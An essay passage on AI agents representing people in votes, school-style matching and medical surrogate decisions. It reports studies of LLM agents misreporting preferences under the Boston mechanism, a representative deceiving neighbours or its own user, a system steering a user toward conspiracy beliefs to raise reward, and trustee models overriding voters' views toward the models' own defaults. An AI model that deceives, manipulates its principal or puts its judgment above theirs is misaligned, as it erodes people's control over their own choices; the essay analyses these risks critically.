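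Some results come from matching markets, where a rule assigns people to places such as schools. Suppose the cooperative has three parking spaces. Ben and Ana both want space 1, then 2, then 3, while Carla wants 2, then 1, then 3. Ben has the highest priority, followed by Ana and then Carla. Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used for school places, every round of assignments is final. Ben gets space 1, Carla gets 2, and Ana is left with 3. If Ana had falsely listed space 2 first, she would have gotten it because she has priority over Carla.

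Deferred acceptance makes that lie unnecessary by keeping assignments provisional. Carla holds space 2 until Ana loses space 1 to Ben, asks for space 2 and displaces her, so Ana gets space 2 by telling the truth. Under this rule, applicants can never gain by lying about their rankings.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on these decisions. Each market had five applicants and five places, and the agents knew everyone's preferences. In markets like those of an earlier experiment with people, the models reported their preferences honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, and people did so about 55% of the time. Under a more efficient variant that sometimes rewards lying, the models were honest 87% of the time and people about 70%.

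Models lied far more often under the Boston mechanism, and the lies often got them better places. Under the more efficient variant, lies often backfired, even in markets where the right lie would have helped. The experiment couldn't show whether the models had misunderstood the rule or overthought it. Gemini also lied fairly often under another strategyproof rule, top trading cycles, in which people exchange their priorities. Across all the rules, models lied slightly more often when the prompt described a job market than an equivalent choice of schools.

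These agents could therefore exploit a simple opportunity, but they sometimes harmed themselves when the rule was complicated. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Ana's representative wouldn't normally know everyone else's preferences, so it would have more trouble finding a lie that would help her. For now, a representative that strategises under a complicated rule could leave an honest principal worse off than one that reports what she wants.

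A simpler procedure might help both people and models see that honesty is safe. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes one for assigning school places, in which a student with top priority at a school says whether it is their favourite of the schools still available. A student who says yes gets the place immediately.

Strategising also makes a representative harder to contest. If Ana sees that hers has ranked the roof last, she can't tell whether it has misread her preferences or is helping the lift win, as in the Borda example. If she corrects the ballot, she may undo a tactic that was helping her. The representative would have to show the ranking it inferred for her beside the ballot and explain the difference. She could then correct the ranking or change the tactic, and might decide that she doesn't want it to deceive her neighbours on her behalf.

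Benefits may also be unequal, because members with a more capable model would find more of the profitable lies, just as the stronger agents in Project Deal got better prices. Using a truthful rule, where one exists, protects members whose representatives are bad at strategy.

### Checking the corrections

A group that can't change its rule can check the corrections instead, for example by holding back any change that doesn't fit a member's record. That might catch Carla if she claims to want everything spent on repairs after years of voting for new trees. But it would also catch Ana, who ranked the lift last in April and now wants it first because of her knee.

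A check for dishonest corrections can block more honest corrections than lies, even if it is fairly accurate. Take a hypothetical set of 100 corrections, 10 of which are lies. A check that stops eight of the lies and a tenth of the honest corrections would block eight lies and nine honest corrections. It would probably also block some people's honest corrections more often than others'. If it compares corrections with a language model's predictions, it will flag people with unusual views more often.

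A consistency check can even protect a lie. If Carla expects the check, she can claim in April that she wants to spend 100% on repairs and repeat that whenever anyone asks, so her record is perfectly consistent. If she later honestly changes the figure to 90, her earlier false answers will count against her.

Asking for evidence creates a different problem. Ana could send a letter from her surgeon to show that she really wants the lift, but she would be revealing her medical history to prove a preference she is entitled to hold without giving a reason. A neighbour who had come to care more about accessibility would have no evidence to send.

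Limiting the size of each edit can allow lies and block honest corrections. Carla's lie raised her report by only 10 points, from 90 to 100, but correcting a mistaken 60 to 90 would have taken 30 points, so a 10-point limit would have blocked only the correction. Limiting the number of edits is hardly better, because a liar may need only one well-timed change, while someone with a badly mistaken profile may need a dozen.

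Giving every member the same word limit does less damage, since nobody has to judge who is sincere. It would stop members from gaining influence through longer messages, as agents did in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues. But a member with an unusual objection would have less chance of being understood, because they have to explain it alone, while a member who wants the roof insulated can rely on others to make the argument. The cooperative could let members use extra words to answer questions about their position, so that unfamiliar views get more space without every agent writing more.

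The most useful evidence may be a record of what the member originally said. If Carla said 90 in her April interview but her profile lists 60, the system can correct it to 90 without judging whether she is sincere. The interview wouldn't support a change to 100. This check works for misreadings as long as the member was honest in the interview, but it can't confirm a real change of mind.

For those, the cooperative could accept any change without evidence until members' positions become visible, because members often need to know what others will do to gain from lying. This would make lies like Ana's in the Borda example much harder to plan. It wouldn't stop Carla from exaggerating under an average, where exaggeration helps her if the result would otherwise fall short of what she wants.

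After that point, members could still change their own votes in the final choice between two budgets, where lying can't help them. Ana's knee operation was in June, so she would have time to update her profile before September. A neighbour who hurt a knee in the second week could still vote for the lift, but might be too late to influence which two budgets reached the vote.

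## Who should prevail when the person and the model disagree?

A neighbour with a newly injured knee has an obvious reason to want something different, but a disagreement between a member and her representative is harder to settle when nothing obvious has changed. Setting aside Ana's own knee, suppose that over the past five years she has voted on six proposals that would have raised the monthly charge, and opposed them all. In September, her representative predicts that she will choose the roof, which would add nothing to the charge. Ana rejects the prediction because she would rather pay €5 a month for the lift and courtyard.

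The representative hasn't misread anything, and its prediction is reasonable. It could still treat Ana's word as final, or vote for whatever it judged best for her in the long run. It could conclude that she had no settled preference until it asked. Or it could show her the six votes as evidence and let her decide how much weight to give them.

### Taking Ana at her word

The simplest argument for doing what Ana says is that the vote is hers, however well anyone else can predict it. Otherwise a neighbour who knew her well enough could vote for her without asking. Ana will also pay the charge and use the lift, and she may know things that six votes can't show, perhaps that the earlier proposals were all for decorations. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out something people cared about could do worse by overruling people than by obeying them.

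But people sometimes ask a system to ignore what they will say later. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. If the assistant must always follow her latest request, her first one was pointless. Ana could likewise have told her representative in April not to let her agree to a higher charge. For a vote, it seems more sensible for the representative to remind her of that instruction, wait a day, and then do as she says.

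Ana might also answer differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They switched the patients' positions and reordered the details to make the repeats harder to spot. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants almost never changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On three controversial pairs, they departed from the choice they made more often 12–14% of the time. Only five participants never changed their answer on any repeated pair.

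Haste doesn't seem to explain this, since people took longer over the unusual answers. Participants wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal on the features the participant cared about. Some may have been indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, and nobody in the study had anything at stake. But Ana's choice between two budgets could be just as close.

One disagreement therefore proves little. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer to a close question 86% of the time, and her representative knows that usual answer 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they can disagree in two ways:

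- The model is wrong and Ana gives her usual answer: 0.20 × 0.86 = 0.172
- The model is right and Ana departs from her usual answer: 0.80 × 0.14 = 0.112

The model is wrong in 61% of these disagreements. If it correctly predicted Ana's usual answer 90% of the time, it would be wrong in 41% of them. Even then, asking her again on another day would be a much milder remedy than overruling her, and if she rejected the better model's prediction a second time, the chance that it was wrong would rise to 81%.

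### A preference that may not exist yet

That calculation assumes Ana has a usual answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common measure. Ana may care about both a low charge and a building that everyone can use, without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. She may have had no view on whether a working lift was worth €5 a month until somebody presented her with that choice. In that case, her representative could have predicted all her earlier behaviour correctly, but there would have been no existing preference about the lift for it to predict.

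Boerstler and colleagues' data fit this idea but don't prove it. The researchers trained a separate model on each session of a person's answers and compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement between a person's own models came from having so few answers per session, since even models of an artificial participant who always answered consistently agreed only 89% of the time. The rest could come from people working out an answer afresh each day, or from moods and lapses that didn't change their underlying preferences.

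Ana may be forming her preference while answering, which would explain how she can sincerely reject a well-supported prediction but wouldn't settle how her representative should vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging an AI system by the norms of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. The cooperative's members could agree, for instance, that a representative may question a direct instruction but must follow it. They could then count Ana's vote without first establishing what she "really" prefers.

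### When the system can change what she wants

If people form preferences while answering questions, whoever designs the questions can influence those preferences. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which a person scores each action an AI system takes, and the score depends on the person's state of mind at the time. A natural aim for the system is to maximize the total of these scores.

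In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores more of the same at +100. Over three steps, the system gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it does best by converting him, and Bob approves in the end. A company that judged its representatives by how often members accepted their predictions would create a similar incentive. Ana's representative could improve its record by persuading her that she is thrifty. Some participants in Fell's energy study came to agree with their agents' answers without any such incentive.

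Sticking to the person's original preferences doesn't solve this. If Bob starts out as a believer, a system loyal to that Bob will keep him one, and will pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious allows the system to act only if

value of acting, as judged by θ ≥ value of not acting, as judged by θ

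for every state of mind θ that the person could reach. Ana's representative couldn't vote for the roof, because the Ana who wants the lift would object, and it couldn't vote for the lift, because the thrifty Ana would. It would have to abstain, which neither of them wants.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best action will work when preferences change. They are more hopeful about finding acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without a theory of how to handle such changes. One such compromise would be for a representative to keep a record of what it told Ana before she answered, so that she or someone else could check whether it had steered her.

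### Voting for her long-term interests

If Ana's past choices and her present words can both mislead, a trustee might do better by asking what would be good for her. The politician Edmund Burke defended this view of representation in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. A trustee might know that insulating the roof would save Ana more on heating than she expects, and it could also avoid acting on her passing moods.

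In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models behave in the two roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 varied American voters, then had four models vote on those voters' behalf on two sets of policies. One set covered contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. The other covered five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

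As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they scored how well off a "yes" and a "no" would leave the voter, from 0 to 100. One version asked for scores in six five-year periods and gave less weight to later ones. A simpler version asked for one short-term and one long-term score and combined them:

value of an option = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

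The trustee chose the option with the higher value. Suppose a model gives the roof a short-term score of 40 and a long-term score of 80 for Ana, and gives the lift and courtyard 70 and 65. The lift and courtyard win by 69 to 48 when α is 0.8, but the roof wins by 72 to 66 when α is 0.2. Somebody can therefore change the outcome by changing α, even though Ana hasn't changed her mind.

On the contested policies, trustees that favoured the long term moved towards the answers the models gave when they weren't representing anyone. Agreement with those default answers rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration, which the models favoured by default, went from 59% to 92%. The shift wasn't universal. Claude Sonnet's trustee votes moved away from its default on the minimum wage, for example. But on average it was large, and it affected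 some voters much more than others:

| Simulated voters | Delegate's agreement with the model's default | Long-term trustee's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On the topics with expert agreement, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the main benefit of the trustee role. However, every model's default answer already matched the experts on all five topics, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned well about each voter's interests or just repeated the model's default answer. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted their views correctly or the trustees had served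 them well. The models are no longer current, but the two larger ones generally shifted more than the smaller ones, so newer models won't necessarily shift less.

If Ana's representative acted as a trustee, it could treat her rejection of the roof as short-sighted. To contest that, she would have to dispute a score for her welfare decades from now. Some people may still want a trustee for certain questions, such as technical ones they have no time to study. Fulay and colleagues say that a system should tell its users when it takes on this role. It should also need their permission, and Ana should be able to override it with a plain instruction.

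### Evidence that Ana can reject

Ana might still find it useful to know what her six votes suggest. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers a case very like hers, in which an AI adviser has modeled both who a user is and who they would like to be, and the user says the description is wrong. Lang suggests that the model may be inaccurate, the user may have changed, or the user may be disowning a value they still hold because it is hard to live up to. The adviser will miss real changes if it never revises its model, but it will go along with excuses if it accepts every revision.

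The user's wording can help show whether the model was wrong ("I never minded paying more") or the user has changed ("I no longer mind"), though someone making excuses could say either. Acting against one's considered principles is also not always a lapse. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that doing so is wrong.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each give reasons and can question the other's. The adviser would point out Ana's six votes and ask what was different this time. If the change was sudden, large and hard to account for, it would need a fuller explanation before revising its model.

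That may suit an adviser, but a representative also has to vote. If it waited for Ana to justify herself, it could miss the deadline or vote against her wishes. It should let her override the vote at once and discuss afterwards whether to correct the profile too. She may be making an exception for this lift, in which case six votes against higher charges are still a fair guide to the next proposal.

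The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". If Ana is torn between saving money and helping her neighbours, her past doesn't contain the answer, and she has to choose. Lang agrees, but thinks the objection doesn't apply to an adviser that leaves the decision to the user. In practice, advising and deciding are harder to separate because, as Lang acknowledges, people may trust a machine's claims about them too readily, so that a false description becomes self-fulfilling. The representative could reduce this risk by presenting the votes without a verdict on Ana's character.

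Lang's proposal is conceptual and includes no trial. It still seems the best approach to Ana's case, because she benefits from her own record and makes the decision herself.

### Should anyone delegate a political judgement?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to political representation by AI even if it accurately predicts the person it represents. On some views of democracy, taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and people don't develop civic virtue by leaving it to software. People also revise their views by talking to others who disagree with them. Even if regular updates kept Ana's profile current, she still wouldn't have talked to the elderly neighbour who struggles with the stairs.

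The group could also lose information and ideas. Lazar and Manuali argue that political argument brings out new information, and that participants sometimes think of proposals no one could have extrapolated from existing opinions. They also doubt that the losing side would accept the result. Anyone can check a majority count of 21 to 19, which answers part of this worry. But the losers might reasonably complain if several winning votes came from representatives of members who had never looked at the question.

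In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people revised their own budgets about as much when they sent an agent as when they took part directly. But even those who took part directly were talking to AI agents, so the study can't show what people lose when they don't meet one another.

The best reply is that some people wouldn't otherwise take part. Ana is travelling. Another member may work nights, care for a sick parent or find the meeting's language difficult. If these members would otherwise say nothing, they give up little participation by using a representative, and the cooperative learns something about what they want. Lazar and Manuali accept part of this argument. They think faithful AI representatives might offer some of the benefits of participatory democracy for little effort. They also think the experiment is worth running, but conclude that "on first principles it seems a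 bad idea".

The reply is weaker when the group could remove the obstacle. Lazar and Manuali favour using language models to translate or simplify information for citizens, which would help members who struggle with the language to speak for themselves. A cooperative that offered only a representative might never translate its papers. Even Ana has to think about the question when she is asked to confirm or reject a prediction, and that preserves a little of what Lazar and Manuali value.

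### Patients who cannot answer back

Ana can at least reject a prediction. A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia often can't, so doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who tries to decide as the patient would have. Surrogates often predict patients' wishes wrongly, and many find the responsibility very stressful. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal to help surrogates with a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model trained on material such as the patient's interviews, health records and messages. Critics thought an earlier proposal, to predict patients' wishes from surveys of people with similar demographics, was disrespectful to the individual.

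Earp and colleagues haven't yet completed their prototype, but other researchers have built a similar tool using somewhat different methods. Its accuracy averaged 70.6%, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates, but it would still be wrong about three times in ten.

Earp and colleagues hope for much higher accuracy. They cite a study of 1,052 people in which simulated agents matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the answers. The survey covered social attitudes, not medical treatment.

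Researchers can't check a prediction with a patient who never recovers, so they ask people who can still decide for themselves about hypothetical illnesses and count how often the tool predicts their answers. This measures how well the tool would work as a delegate. But Earp and colleagues want it to follow a patient's deeper values where these conflict with the choice the patient would have made. If someone would have refused a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles, the tool shouldn't recommend refusing it. This makes the tool partly a trustee, and recommending the drip would count as a mistake on the usual accuracy test.

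Some objections concern how the tool would affect the people around the patient. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue that calling such a system a patient's "digital twin" invites misplaced trust. In engineering, a digital twin is a model of a physical object, such as a turbine, that is continuously updated with measurements of that object. Annoni and colleagues identify three things the term might mean for a person and argue that current systems satisfy none of them, not even the most basic, which is that the system's answers closely resemble the person's own. A grieving family might still feel that the answers came from the patient.

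Relatives might also feel they had to prove the prediction wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. Their proposal would let families ignore the tool unless the patient had wanted it used, and would keep relatives and clinicians responsible for the decision. A reviewer of their paper doubted that families would feel free to ignore the tool once hospitals had adopted it. Earp and colleagues accept this risk and recommend small, controlled trials first.

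Patients have the best chance to contest a prediction before they lose the ability to decide. Some critics would rather spend the money on advance directives, in which people set out their wishes beforehand, than on prediction tools, but decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write them. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion to combine the two by having the tool draft a directive that the person then edits. The person should first answer questions about a few scenarios, so that the draft doesn't sway their answers. They could also choose which records the tool may use and name someone who may overrule it.

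After that, a relative has to contest the prediction, and needs something specific to contest. In an example that Earp and colleagues quote, the tool cites an email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate, as had happened to a friend's father. John's brother could reply that John later changed his mind. He would find it much harder to answer a bare "80% likely to refuse". But the tool's stated reason may not be what produced its prediction, so the family should be able to read the email itself. Disagreeing with the tool might also lead relatives to notice that their own wishes, or the cost of care, had influenced them.

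Some patients have no one to contest a prediction for them. A prediction of their preferences could help these patients most, because doctors may have no other evidence of what they wanted, but there is no one who knows them to notice if it is wrong. Earp and colleagues call for institutional safeguards in these cases. A hospital could appoint an independent advocate, with access to the same records, to look for reasons to doubt the prediction. The advocate should also pay attention to anything the patient can still express, even if it no longer legally counts as a decision.
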